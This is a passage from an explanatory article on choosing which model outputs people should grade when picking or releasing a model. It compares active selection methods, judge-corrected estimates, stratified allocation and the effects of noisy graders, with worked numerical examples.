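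### What changes when people grade the outputs

Because Durmazkeser and colleagues used reference answers, their results don't carry over directly to a team that asks people to grade outputs.

One reference answer is enough to score every candidate on a request, but a grade covers only one output, so ten candidates need ten grades per request. A method that chooses only requests would waste many of those grades on models it has nearly ruled out. In the example above, the team should have A's and B's answers graded but not C's, so it needs a rule for choosing models as well as requests. Grading an answer can be quicker than writing a reference, though.

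The replay also makes disagreement look more informative than it would be with human graders, because the same kind of similarity score measures both how much two outputs differ and how good each one is. Two summaries with different wording will usually get different scores against a reference, even if readers would find them equally good. The result also depends heavily on which score is used. On XSum, a set of news summaries, finding a model within 0.1% of the best took 85% fewer labels with a score based on shared word sequences, but 50% fewer with one that compares meanings.

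Zouhar and colleagues replayed scores that people had given, using human ratings of translations from a 2023 competition covering nine language pairs. They chose a subset of source texts, ranked the competing systems by their human scores on those texts, and compared the result with the ranking on the full set. They tried several rules for choosing texts, including:

- texts on which an automatic metric ranks the systems most nearly as it does overall
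- texts on which the systems' outputs are least alike
- texts on which the automatic scores vary most between systems
- texts with the lowest automatic scores, which are probably the hardest

To match the accuracy of a random sample, these rules needed 71%, 77%, 81% and 85% as many texts, respectively. On a small set of human-rated summaries, the best rule needed 71% as many. These savings are much smaller than Select-LLM's largest, even though they are measured against random sampling rather than the strongest alternative. The aims also differ, because Zouhar and colleagues want to rank all the models correctly, not only identify the best one.

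Their results depended on the automatic metric. Selection based on metrics that only match strings of characters or words did the same as random selection or worse. The researchers also advise against selecting the hardest texts, because this can disadvantage a model whose own mistakes helped determine which texts count as hard, and because hard texts tend to take people longer to grade.

Accounting for grading time helped about as much as choosing a better selection rule. The researchers estimated grading time from the length of each text, then chose texts to fit a fixed amount of time. This raised the accuracy of random selection by 2.3 points. Without time estimates, the best rule beat random selection by about 1.7 points. The estimates had a correlation of only 0.24 with real grading times, so a team that has recorded how long its graders take could probably do better.

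Zouhar and colleagues' rules all choose the texts before grading starts, producing a sorted list that graders can work down until the money runs out. Model Selector, CODA and Select-LLM need the label for each item before choosing the next, which is awkward when an outside company does the grading or many graders work at once.

### Requests that arrive one at a time

A team may also have to choose a model while requests are still coming in. *Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this case called Online LLM Picker. Each request arrives once, and the method must decide immediately whether to get a reference answer for it.

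The method treats each model's output in turn as if it were the correct answer, and calculates how much the models' scores would vary, giving more weight to the models most likely to be best. It multiplies the largest of these variances by the remaining entropy about which model is best, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result, subject to a lower limit, is the probability of asking for a reference. If the method asks with a probability of 10%, it counts the answer ten times to correct for the requests it skipped. Meanwhile, users get the output of whichever model is currently leading.

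In Turrin and colleagues' replays on ten datasets with over 130 models, the method found the best model with up to 72% fewer reference answers than the strongest alternative, and its regret was up to 2.5 times lower. The saving was smaller when a slightly worse model was acceptable. The median saving was 33% for finding a model within 1% of the best, but 7% for one within 2.5%, and on two of the ten datasets the method needed 20% and 28% more answers than the strongest alternative.

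The two methods that work from a fixed pool also save less at looser tolerances. The table gives the number of labels or reference answers saved compared with the strongest alternative on each dataset.

| Method | Largest saving for the exact best model | Median saving, within 0.1% of the best | Median saving, within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Selector | 94% | 70% | 43% |
| Select-LLM | 82% | 47% | 38% |
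| Online LLM Picker | 72% | 29% | 33% |

The largest savings come from tests that require finding the exact best model, so they come partly from distinguishing models that a company might consider equally good. A team that would ignore a one-point difference should plan on saving about a third of its labels rather than nine-tenths.

In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) use a method that chooses both the tasks and the agents to test. In each round, it picks a task and two agents, receives a noisy score for each agent, and updates its ranking of all the agents. They tested it on invented data and on eight agents that play 57 Atari video games. They generated new Atari scores from published averages and spreads, so the experiment is partly a simulation.

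Averaging each agent's scores was among the best methods on the invented data but the worst on Atari. Its error in finding the top three agents there was about seven times that of Elo, the chess rating system, which counts only wins and losses. In an average, a large lead in one game can outweigh many small losses in others. For a company that tests an assistant on many kinds of work, how it combines the grades may therefore matter more than which grades it collects. The study provides less evidence about choosing grades, because most of the methods picked their tasks at random. When tasks ranked the agents very differently, the best method picked most of its tasks from a small, representative set.

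### Stopping when no label can change the choice

All the selection methods so far take the label budget as given. PORTAL, Zhang and colleagues' program for choosing an image classifier batch by batch, also decides when to stop labeling. Each batch has its own label budget.

PORTAL sorts images into strata according to what the candidates predict. For example, images that the incumbent classifies as dogs and the challenger as horses form one stratum. It estimates how common each true class is in each stratum, and from that the accuracy of every candidate. A single label updates all of these estimates at once. After each label, PORTAL goes through four steps:

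1. Find the leader, which is the candidate with the highest expected accuracy.
2. Check whether any rival could overtake it if all the remaining labels went the rival's way. If none could, stop.
3. Calculate an upper limit on what further labels could be worth. If it is no more than the price of one label, stop.
4. Otherwise, query the stratum where one label has the highest decision value. If the value is zero everywhere, query the stratum that most reduces uncertainty about the gap between the leader and a rival that could still win.

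Suppose the incumbent leads one rival, and they disagree in two strata. Stratum X has 10% of the images. Including the prior, 6 of its 10 labels match the incumbent's prediction and 2 match the rival's. Stratum Y has 30% of the images, and 3 of its 6 labels match the incumbent's prediction and 2 match the rival's. The incumbent's expected lead is 0.1 × (6 − 2)/10 + 0.3 × (3 − 2)/6, or 9 percentage points.

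If two labels remain, the best case for the rival is that both come from stratum Y and match its prediction. It would then be 3.75 points ahead in Y but still 4 points behind in X, so PORTAL stops. With three labels, the rival could end up 2.7 points ahead, so PORTAL continues under the second part of step 4. No single label could change the leader, so the one-label decision value is zero in both strata, and a method that looked only one label ahead would stop here, as in the earlier pass-or-fail example.

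For one rival, the limit in step 3 is (√(*d*² + *s*²) − *d*)/2, where *d* is the leader's expected lead and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference between the leader and the rival. With several rivals, PORTAL adds up their limits. If the lead is 2 points and the standard deviation is 3, the limit is 0.80 points. With normally distributed beliefs, perfect information would be worth only 0.45 points, so the limit errs on the high side and can allow labels that aren't worth their price.

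Zhang and colleagues tested PORTAL on PACS, a set of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, with a classifier trained only on the photos. An altered version of the classifier usually did better than the original, but its accuracy fell to 22.6% when the images arrived sorted by class. On the same images, the original scored 50.9% and PORTAL scored 51.3%. PORTAL avoided that drop, but a team that used only the original would have done nearly as well there.

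A second PACS experiment gives better evidence that choosing batch by batch can help. Always using a different altered version lowered accuracy by 5.8 points. Using it only in batches where it made fewer mistakes on three labeled images raised accuracy by 2.3 points. With those labeled images left out of the score, the gain was 1.8 points, or 0.9 if the three images were chosen at random. This experiment tests the general idea more than PORTAL's own rule, because the researchers picked the images on which the two versions' predicted probabilities differed most instead of using decision value.

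On CIFAR-10-C, the set of corrupted photographs described earlier, PORTAL used 91% fewer labels than the most accurate competing selection rule. On CIFAR-100-C, a similar set with 100 classes instead of 10, it used 95% fewer, again with slightly higher accuracy. The competing rule always used every label it was allowed, so the comparison mostly shows the benefit of stopping early. As before, a fixed choice that needed no labels did slightly better than PORTAL.

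In further tests on PACS, nearly all of PORTAL's saving in labels came from step 2. Removing step 3 changed nothing at the label price the researchers used in their main test. From the same starting evidence, PORTAL used 86 labels, while a version that stopped only when it was confident in the leader used 393 and was equally accurate. When PORTAL had stopped because no rival could win, collecting five more labels changed its choice 0.3% of the time and did not improve average accuracy.

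That result depends on each batch having a small label allowance, which soon leaves too few labels for another model to catch up with the leader. A team with 300 queries for one decision would reach that point much later, and until then its only reason to stop would be the price of each grade.

Old labels can also make PORTAL stop requesting new ones too soon. In one test, Zhang and colleagues abruptly changed which predictions were correct. A version that gave all past labels full weight treated the choice as settled and requested no new labels, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Gradually reducing the weight of old labels brought accuracy back to 68%. A company that reuses last month's grades takes a similar risk if its users' needs have changed.

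### When the calculation says to buy nothing

*HB-PVI* (Olayinka, 2026) studies a decision where it turned out not to be worth collecting any labels. A program recognizes activities such as household tasks from the motion sensors in people's phones. It can use one model for everybody, or adapt the model to a new user with up to ten labeled examples from that person. Labels arrive in time order, so the method decides only whether to collect another, not which one.

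Before buying a label, HB-PVI calculates its decision value and compares that with its price. At the study's main settings, the value was exactly zero in all 470 decisions (ten possible labels for each of 47 people), so the method bought no labels and gave everyone the general model.

HB-PVI adapts the model only if it estimates at least a 90% chance that F1 will rise by more than 0.01 and at most a 10% chance that F1 will fall. The zeros mean that no single label could satisfy both conditions for anybody. A longer run of labels might still have been worth buying, because HB-PVI evaluates only one label ahead.

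Other results in the study support buying no labels. With the best adaptation method, ten labels raised F1 by 0.002 on average, and Olayinka set their cost at 0.01. The person who benefited most gained 0.017, so even perfectly predicting who would benefit could have added very little. The conclusion depends on the cost of labels. HB-PVI's policy was the best tested in 199 of 216 combinations of costs and thresholds, but when labels were free it was best in only 61% of the combinations.

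At the main settings, HB-PVI made the same choices as a policy of never buying labels, so the study doesn't show that calculating the value each time improves on that simpler policy. It does show that the average benefit to a model from more labels can be less than their cost.

### The right pick, low regret or payoff after costs

The methods differ in what they aim for when choosing labels, and researchers often judge them by something else.

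| Method | Aim when choosing labels | Main test | Allows for the cost of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Selector | Information about which model is best | Finding the best model | No |
| CODA | Information about which model is best | Regret over the first 100 labels | No |
| Select-LLM | Disagreement between likely winners | Finding the best model | No |
| Online LLM Picker | Disagreement and remaining uncertainty | Regret, and finding the best model | No |
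| Rules of Zouhar and colleagues | Texts likely to give the full ranking | Agreement with the full ranking | In one version |
| PORTAL | Expected gain in accuracy | Accuracy and number of labels | Yes |
| HB-PVI | None (labels come in a fixed order) | F1 gained, minus costs | Yes |

CODA's regret on the median task averaged 0.7 percentage points over the first 100 labels, compared with 1.8 for Model Selector and 2.3 for random sampling. But on CoLA, CODA failed, and its regret averaged 22 points. That single failure removed most of its lead in the average over all 26 tasks, which was 1.9 points for CODA, 2.0 for Model Selector and 2.4 for random sampling. A team making one launch decision can't assume its task will be like the median one.

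Select-LLM can also find the best model more often than other methods but make worse mistakes when it misses. Durmazkeser and colleagues measured this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, at the budget where Select-LLM chose the best model in 70% of pools. The 95th-percentile gap, which only the worst 5% of pools exceeded, was 14.4% for Select-LLM and 2.4% for random sampling. At that stage, at least one other method had a smaller gap than Select-LLM on about half of the datasets. By the time Select-LLM chose correctly in 90% of pools, its 95th-percentile gap on GSM8K had fallen to 0.6%, the smallest of any method. A team whose budget might run out early should therefore check how bad the wrong choices are as well as how often they happen.

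Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether decision value is a better way to choose which examples to label. They kept PORTAL's beliefs, budget and stopping rule fixed on PACS and changed only how it chose labels. Accuracy was about 59.3% in every case. Random choice needed 133 labels, choosing by disagreement needed 97, and choosing by decision value needed 86. Decision value needed only 12% fewer labels than disagreement, a much smaller saving than PORTAL got from its stopping rule. The test did not include information gain about the best candidate, which is the rule Model Selector and CODA use, so it does not show whether decision value would beat that rule too.

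## Replays that test whether a more precise score gives a better choice

A team could spend its grading budget on estimating each model's average quality as precisely as possible and decide afterwards, instead of choosing which outputs to grade with one decision in mind. It would not have to state payoffs or a prior before grading, and it could use the long-established theory of survey sampling. An LLM judge strengthens this approach because it can score every output before people grade any.

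### Removing the bias from a selective sample

Active testing means choosing test items so that the estimate of a model's performance has as little error as possible. In *Active Testing* (2021), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues sample an item more often when the model is more likely to have got it wrong. A plain average would then make the model look worse than it is, because hard items are overrepresented. They correct this bias with inverse-probability weights, the same kind of correction that Sawade and colleagues used to compare two models.

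Suppose a model has produced four outputs, A, B, C and D, and only D is bad, so the failure rate is 25%. The team can grade only one output. It suspects D, so it selects D with probability 40% and each of the others with probability 20%. If a fail counts as 1 and a pass as 0, the expected estimate of the failure rate without weights is 40%, which is too high.

Each output's weight is its share of the pool divided by its selection probability. D's weight is 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, and each of the others has a weight of 0.25/0.20 = 1.25. The expected result is now 0.40 × 0.625 = 25%, which is the true failure rate.

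A single estimate will still be far off, since it is 62.5% if the team draws D and zero otherwise. But its variance is 0.094, half the 0.188 from drawing each output with equal probability. If the team knew that only D could fail and always selected it, the weight would be 0.25 and one grade would give the exact failure rate. If the team wrongly trusted D and selected it only 5% of the time, the weight would be 5 and the variance 1.19, over six times that of drawing with equal probability. The weights remove the bias in every case, but the estimate is precise only if the team can predict fairly well which outputs fail.

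Kossen and colleagues therefore train other models to predict the mistakes. In one test, using a network's own uncertainty as the guide was worse than random sampling. The best guide was a random forest, a simpler kind of model that tends to make different mistakes. On three larger image tests, active testing guided by groups of networks needed between a quarter and a half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision.

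They also tried choosing items by information gain about the model's parameters, a popular method for training, but it did worse than choosing by plain uncertainty. An item whose correct label is nearly random teaches a model little, but it still counts toward the average.

### Correcting the scores of an LLM judge

In prediction-powered inference, an LLM judge scores every output and people grade a random sample. The team then subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's average score on all the outputs.

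Suppose the judge passes 82% of the challenger's 5,000 outputs. In a random sample of 300, it passes 81% and the human graders pass 75%. The judge's pass rate is 6 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 5,000 is 76%. The precision of this estimate depends on how much the judge's errors vary, not on how much the grades vary. If the judge and the graders disagree on 10% of outputs, the errors have a variance of about 0.096, compared with 0.1875 for the grades, so the team needs about half as many grades for the same precision. If they disagree on 25%, the variance is about 0.246, and the team would do better to ignore the judge or give its scores less weight.

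Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, combine this correction with selective sampling. Each output has its own probability π of going to a person, and the estimate is the average over all outputs of:

- judge's score + (grade − judge's score)/π, if a person graded the output
- judge's score alone, if nobody did

The variance is smallest when π is proportional to the typical size of the judge's error on that kind of output. In replays of a survey taken after the 2020 US election, the goal was to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's messaging, using a program that predicted each person's answer from their background. A method that used these predictions and also chose whom to ask needed over 85% fewer responses than an ordinary random sample, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample corrected with the same predictions. Where an ordinary sample needs 1,000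 responses, the predictions cut the number to about 200, and choosing whom to ask cuts it to about 150. Choosing mattered more in census data on age and income, where the method needed over 60% fewer responses than the corrected random sample.

As with output D, the danger is a judge that is confident and wrong. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, reduce this risk by moving the sampling probabilities partway toward equal. The new probability is proportional to π^(1−ρ) × *u*^ρ, where π is the original selective probability, *u* is the probability under random sampling, and ρ runs from 0 (fully selective) to 1 (fully random). They estimate the size of the prediction errors from a first batch of labels, then choose the ρ with the smallest worst-case variance over a range of possible mistakes in those estimates.

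With large samples and a good enough estimate of the best ρ, the method's estimate is provably at least as precise as those from selective and random sampling. In three text-labeling tasks guided by GPT‑4o's stated confidence, which was often too high, the method was essentially never worse than either. But it is sensitive to how large a range of mistakes the user allows for.

Angelopoulos and colleagues add the question of how to split a budget between the judge and people. Let *V* be the variance of the human grades, *M* the judge's mean squared error, and *c* the price of a judge's score divided by the price of a human grade. If people grade a random share of what the judge scores, the best share is:

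- share for human grading = √(*c* × *M*/(*V* − *M*))

When *M* is at least *V*/(1 + *c*), the judge isn't worth using. Suppose a judge's score costs 2 cents, a human grade costs $5, *V* is 0.1875 and *M* is 0.10. The best share is then 6.8%. With $1,500, the team would buy about 4,190 judge's scores and 283 human grades, and its estimate would typically miss by 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points if it bought 300 human grades and didn't use the judge.

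Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the share depend on the judge's expected error. When they estimated how often GPT‑4 beats Claude 2.1, this method reached a set precision for about 40% of the usual cost. But the expensive rater in that test was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten votes per comparison. On a dataset with human labels, varying the share improved little on a fixed one. The 40% figure also relied on error estimates from comparisons of other models. Without such data, they began with 200 expensive labels. Those labels still count toward the estimate, but they would use two-thirds of a 300-query budget.

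In the one-at-a-time version of active inference, a program can't return to an output it has skipped. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit by choosing each item from everything still unlabeled, and it can also update its predictions after each label. Across eight datasets, this was more efficient than the one-at-a-time version in the vast majority of settings. Compared with random sampling, the extra flexibility sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. The paper also compares its method with prediction-powered active testing, a closely related method that combines the weights of active testing with a correction based on predictions. In the published experiments on that method, the predictions used for the correction stay fixed, while the model that guides the selection can keep learning.

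### Sending grades where outcomes vary

A team can also divide the outputs into strata and decide only how many to grade in each. Let *a* be a stratum's share of traffic, *S* the standard deviation of the grades within it, and *n* the number of grades it gets. The overall score is the average of the strata's mean grades, weighted by *a*. If the strata are large, the score's variance is the sum of *a*²*S*²/*n* over the strata.

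One more grade in a stratum reduces this sum by about *a*²*S*²/*n*². If the reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the team could improve the estimate by moving a grade there. At the best allocation the reductions are therefore equal, which means that *aS*/*n* is the same in every stratum:

- *n* proportional to *a* × *S*

Under this rule, called Neyman allocation, a stratum where every output passes needs hardly any grades, however much traffic it has, because its grades don't vary. When all strata vary equally, the rule assigns grades in proportion to traffic.

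The right *S* depends on what the team wants to estimate. Suppose 80% of the assistant's requests are for writing and 20% are for code. On writing, each version passes half the time, and the two versions get different results on only 1% of requests. On code, the challenger passes 90% of requests and the incumbent 80%, independently of each other. The challenger is therefore 2 points better overall. People grade both versions' answers to 150 requests, which uses all 300 of the team's queries.

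For the challenger's own score, the standard deviation is 0.5 on writing and 0.3 on code. For the difference between the versions, it is 0.1 on writing, because they nearly always succeed or fail together, and 0.5 on code. Neyman allocation then gives:

| Most precise estimate of | Writing requests | Code requests | Typical error in the challenger's score | Typical error in the difference | Chance of choosing the challenger |
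|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The challenger's score | 130 | 20 | 3.8 points | 2.3 points | 80% |
| The incumbent's score | 125 | 25 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points | 83% |
| The difference | 67 | 83 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points | 91% |

A team that wants the most precise score for either version uses most of its grades on writing, where the outcomes vary most. But nearly all of that variation is shared by the two versions, so it cancels when they are compared. If the team instead aims for the most precise estimate of the difference between the versions, its chance of a wrong choice falls from about 20% to 9%, but it learns less about how good either version is.

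Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, found the same conflict in medicine. They wanted to compare the odds of an enlarged heart in patients over and under 40, using X-rays that only experts can label reliably. The best labels for estimating the ratio of the odds differ from the best labels for estimating the rate in each group. They derived how much each X-ray contributes to the variance of the ratio, then chose which X-rays to label to minimize that variance. At best, this matched the precision of nearly three times as many randomly chosen labels. A team can apply the same reasoning to compare two models.

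### A test on preference data and 19 systems

Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used replays in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* to find out which of these techniques are worth adding to a simple one. They took human preferences between pairs of outputs from three datasets: AlpacaFarm (648 pairs), Chatbot Arena (2,870) and HelpSteer3 (2,017). They also used AttributedQA, in which 19 question-answering systems answered the same 1,000 questions and people judged whether the cited evidence supported the answers.

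Their simple method uses the judge's scores only to rank the items. It cuts the ranked list into ten equal bins, and people grade the same fraction of each bin. The estimate is the average of the human grades, weighted by bin size. With a quarter of the items graded, a random sample without bins had 1.07 to 1.62 times as much error as this method on the preference datasets, and nearly three times as much for one of the question-answering systems.

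Correcting this estimate with the judge's scores reduced its error only slightly. Without bins, a linear correction cut the error on the preference data by about 5% to 38%. With the items sorted into ten bins, the best linear correction cut it by only 1.00% to 5.27%, and Liu and colleagues needed all the human labels to find that correction. Binning had already used most of the information in the scores, because items in the same bin have similar scores.

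Changing how many outputs people grade in each bin had much larger effects. The team doesn't know how much the grades vary in each bin before people grade the outputs, so Liu and colleagues estimated this variation from the judge's probabilities and then applied Neyman's rule. The estimate's error fell for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, and rose for the other six, by as much as 71.7%.

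The system with the largest reduction had five bins in which either every answer had adequate evidence or none did, so the grades were more useful in other bins. For the system with the largest increase, the judge gave the answers in the top bin probabilities near 1 of being acceptable, and the rule cut that bin from 25 grades to 5, but people accepted only 77% of those answers. Making the judge's probabilities less extreme reduced the error in 20 of the 27 cases Liu and colleagues tested, and making them more extreme increased it in 26.

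Robust sampling, a form of active inference, had less estimate error than random sampling with the same correction for 18 of the 19 systems, but it beat the simple binned average for only four. An earlier form of active inference beat the binned average for seven. Robust sampling also controls only the expected number of labels, and it went over the budget of 250 in about 48% of runs. For a team with a fixed budget and no past grades to learn from, the binned average is therefore the precision method that others need to outperform. Liu and colleagues suggest five to ten bins, or fewer when the budget is small.

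### Did more precise scores pick the best system?

In another replay, Liu and colleagues collected 250 labels for each of the 19 systems and recorded how often the system with the highest estimate was actually the best. They compared several ways of dividing the labels among the bins. Three began with a pilot of 50 labels, spread in proportion to bin size, and later averaged all the labels in each bin, including those from the pilot.

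| How the labels were divided | Systems with less estimate error than under equal fractions | Best system chosen | Pairs of systems in the wrong order | Share of the true top three found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fraction of every bin | – | 99.07% | 6.68% | 96.16% |
| By the judge's confidence | 13 of 19 | 97.21% | 6.85% | 94.49% |
| Pilot, then by the judge's confidence | 17 of 19 | 98.67% | 6.41% | 96.08% |
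| Pilot, then by what the pilot showed | 14 of 19 | 99.30% | 6.43% | 94.21% |
| Pilot, then halfway between the previous two | 17 of 19 | 99.40% | 5.99% | 95.86% |

Dividing the labels by the judge's confidence made most of the scores more precise, but it tripled the rate of choosing the wrong system, from 0.93% to 2.79% of replays. With 100 labels per system, that rate rose from 10.10% to 14.21%. With 350, both methods were almost always right, with error rates of 0.16% and 0.74%.

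The main reason is that dividing the labels by confidence increased the estimate error for the best system by 51%. That system had a true score of 71.4%, and the next two had 65.5% and 63.3%. Precise scores for the lowest-scoring systems could not make up for this, because those systems were unlikely to be chosen.

The runner-up is 5.9 points worse than the best system, so every wrong choice has a regret of at least 5.9 points. If nearly all the wrong choices were the runner-up, the average regret at 100 labels per system was about 0.6 points with equal fractions and about 0.8 points with the judge's confidence. At 250 labels, both averages were below 0.2 points. The extra precision therefore did some harm at 100 labels per system but little at 250.

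Liu and colleagues put the questions in one random order for all the systems, so many systems were labeled on the same questions and part of their error canceled when they were compared. Labeling equal fractions picked the best system 99.07% of the time with this shared order and 98.04% with a separate random order for each system, so separate orders made wrong choices about twice as common. Dividing by the judge's confidence gives systems different quotas, which reduced the overlap in questions. Averaged over all pairs of systems, the lost overlap accounted for about 80% of the added error in the score differences. Between the winner and its two closest rivals, it accounted for only 9% and 22%, and the rest came from less precise individual scores.

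More precise scores sometimes came with better choices. The last method in the table had less estimate error than equal fractions for 17 of the 19 systems, chose the best system most often, and put the fewest pairs in the wrong order. But the method that relied on the pilot alone had more estimate error for all 19 systems than the one that relied on the judge's confidence after a pilot, and it still picked the best system more often (99.30% against 98.67%). Bias may explain this. When early results influence how many more labels a bin gets, averaging all its labels can shift the score, in this case by up to 1.83 points. A shift that happened to favor the best system would have helped to select it, but a team could not count on that happening elsewhere.

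These results are good evidence that reducing the error in each system's score doesn't guarantee a better choice. They don't show how selecting outputs to make the scores precise compares with selecting them to improve the decision, because every method gave each system the same number of labels. A method designed to improve the decision would soon have stopped grading the weakest systems.

### Margins of error that are too small

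When a model has to meet a minimum score, the team should estimate the model's own score, but it also needs to know how far off the estimate might be. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true score in 95% of replays. Liu and colleagues found that some of the methods with precise estimates gave intervals that were too narrow. For the method that chose the best system most often, the intervals contained the true score in 88.09% to 93.54% of replays, depending on the system. For the method that relied on the pilot alone, the range was 75.24% to 91.22%.

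Bias explains part of this. The rest comes from using only a few grades to estimate how much a bin varies. If a person grades two outputs from a bin and passes both, the bin appears to have no variation at all. To isolate this effect, Liu and colleagues combined the labels in a different way, which has no bias and gives a variance estimate that is correct on average. The intervals still contained the true score only 84.97% to 92.99% of the time. For most systems, between a quarter and nearly half of the replays gave a variance estimate less than half the true variance, and occasional very large estimates balanced these out. When they instead used a variance calculated from the complete human labels, coverage rose to between 93.97% and 95.20%.

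Fixed quotas avoid the bias that comes from letting a pilot influence the allocation, but they don't solve the problem of small bins. With 100 labels, one system's intervals contained the true score only 85.53% of the time. A company that releases a model when the model's whole interval lies above the floor would approve substandard models more often than it intended. It can reduce this risk by using fewer bins, or by testing its procedure on an old set in which people have graded every output.

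### Where the two aims coincide

Precision and decision value usually recommend the same grades once the team works out which quantity the decision depends on.

| Decision | Quantity to estimate precisely | Grades that add precision but rarely change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model meet a floor? | Its own score | Any, once the score is clearly above or below the floor |
| Should the challenger replace the incumbent? | The difference on the same requests | Requests where both succeed or fail together |
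| Which of several models is best? | Differences between the leader and its close rivals | Grades for models that are far behind |
| Which model should handle each kind of request? | The difference within each kind | Kinds of request where one model is clearly ahead |

With two versions, a team can therefore use the precision methods almost unchanged. It can sort requests into bins by the difference between the judge's scores for the two answers, have people grade both answers, and estimate the average difference between the grades. In the three-stratum example, the grades that most reduced the error in that estimate also had the highest decision value.

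With many candidates, no single estimate is enough, because the differences that matter depend on which models could still be chosen. A team could first grade a few outputs from every model, then grade more from the leaders. But if a model survives because of lucky early grades, its score will be too high on average, so the team should use fresh grades if it wants an unbiased final score.

### The case for a general-purpose score

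A precise score can help with decisions that nobody foresaw when the grading began. Suppose the new assistant passes 85% of ordinary requests and 60% of tax questions, and tax questions make up 10% of traffic. Its overall pass rate is 82.5%, above the required minimum of 80%. If tax season raises their share to 30%, the rate falls to 77.5%. A team that has measured both pass rates can calculate this without more grading, but a team that graded only the requests on which two versions differed would have to start again.

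Outsiders can also check a general-purpose score more easily. Given the list of outputs, the sampling rule and the grades, an auditor can repeat the calculation without accepting the company's prior or its view of the stakes. An auditor can do the same with selective sampling if the team records each output's selection probability. However, Model Selector, CODA and Select-LLM always select the item they rank highest. The other items have no chance of selection at that step, so an auditor can't use inverse-probability weights to recover an unbiased average.

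The team also doesn't have to state payoffs to report a score. A hospital and a game studio could use the same pass rate with very different floors. The people who commission the grading may not know who will use the result, and if they guessed at one user's payoffs, they might choose grades that are little use to another.

This flexibility has limits. An average weighted by traffic counts a wrong dose of medicine the same as a clumsy sentence unless the grading scale separates them, so it already contains a judgment about stakes. A score also applies only to the version that people graded, so next month's challenger will need new grades. And if the company makes one choice and never looks at the scores again, it gets no benefit from the flexibility but still runs a greater risk of a wrong decision, as in the example with writing and code.

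A team can often identify the better version reliably and still get a rough estimate of quality. In the running example, the two versions answer 1,000 of 5,000 requests differently, and comparing 300 of those answers identifies the better version 99.3% of the time. If the team instead used 60 of those 300 queries to grade a random sample of the shared answers, it would still identify the better version 98.7% of the time. It would also know the pass rate of the shared answers, which make up four-fifths of what users see, to within about 6 points. That estimate is too rough to publish but precise enough to reveal a serious problem.

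## How noisy, biased and disagreeing graders change the choice of queries

Replays treat every stored label as the truth, but people who grade the same output often disagree. Some make random mistakes. Some share a bias with everyone in their grader pool, such as a liking for confident answers. Others want different things from the assistant, so no single grade is correct. More grades reduce the effect of random mistakes, but they can't settle whose wishes the company should follow, and they can't remove a shared bias if they come from the same pool.

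### What random errors cost

A grader who is never wrong gives up to 1 bit of information about a yes-or-no question. If the grader is wrong 25% of the time, a question whose two answers were equally likely still has 0.81 bits of entropy after the grade, so the grade gives at most 0.19 bits. Error rates near that level are plausible even for professionals. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as two people would on questions with two possible answers if each independently erred 18% of the time.

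Grading errors also reduce decision value, sometimes to zero. In the earlier example, where a team was 70% sure the challenger was better, one comparison was worth 0.88 good answers per hundred requests when graders were right 80% of the time. At 75% accuracy it is worth 0.65. Below about 61% it is worth nothing, because the challenger would still be the better choice even if the grade favored the incumbent.

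Random errors also distort pass rates, even when graders are as likely to fail a good output as to pass a bad one. If graders are wrong 25% of the time, a model that truly passes 90% of requests appears to pass 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 70%, and would fail an 80% floor however many outputs people graded. In a comparison, the same errors halve the apparent gap between two versions. The better version still scores higher on average, but the team needs about four times as many grades to detect the difference.

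A team that always grades the output it is most uncertain about can waste its budget on outputs that are merely hard to grade. Suppose the team has no idea which version answers request A better, and graders judge such answers correctly only 55% of the time. On request B, the team is 80% sure which answer is better, and graders are right 95% of the time. The grade on A is harder to predict, but it provides only 0.007 bits of information about which answer is better, compared with 0.49 bits for the grade on B. Bıyık and colleagues' rule for choosing a robot's queries avoids this mistake by correcting for the grader's uncertainty.

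The same correction applies to the three-stratum example. If the noise on the hard requests of stratum 3 were 0.4 instead of 0.2, a grade there would be worth 0.0050 instead of 0.0077, which is still more than the 0.0032 from stratum 2. If those requests also took graders twice as long, stratum 2 would be a better use of grading time.

*Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) describes two ways to collect training labels when labelers make mistakes. The first repeatedly requests another label for the image whose combined label is least certain, until the budget runs out. The second keeps requesting labels for an image until confidence in its combined label passes a threshold or the image reaches a maximum number of labels. The maximum prevents a few difficult images from using up the budget. A release team that collects repeated grades for the same output needs a similar limit.

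It is hard to predict which outputs graders will disagree about. In *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, Zhang and Çöltekin (2026) trained models to predict from a text alone how much its ratings would vary. The best correlations between predicted and actual variance were 0.39 for offensive language, 0.45 for hate speech and 0.31 for toxicity. Predictions that weak might help a team avoid the outputs graders disagree about most, but the team should check the predictions against a few real grades.

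### More outputs or more graders per output

Suppose a team has *K* people grade each of *N* outputs and averages all the grades. Let σₒ² be the variance in true quality between outputs, and σ₉² the variance between graders of the same output. If graders err independently, then:

- variance of the average = σₒ²/*N* + σ₉²/(*N* × *K*)

If the team pays only for grades, and they all cost the same, the budget fixes *N* × *K*. The second term is then the same for every plan, and the first is smallest when *N* is as large as possible. The team should therefore have one person grade each output.

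The answer can change if each output has a cost of its own. Let *c*ₒ be that cost, *c*₉ the cost of a grade, and *B* the budget. The budget pays for *B*/(*c*ₒ + *K* × *c*₉) outputs, so:

- variance = (σₒ² + σ₉²/*K*) × (*c*ₒ + *K* × *c*₉)/*B*

Adding graders makes the first bracket smaller and the second larger. The product is smallest at:

- *K*\* = √(*c*ₒ × σ₉²/(*c*₉ × σₒ²))

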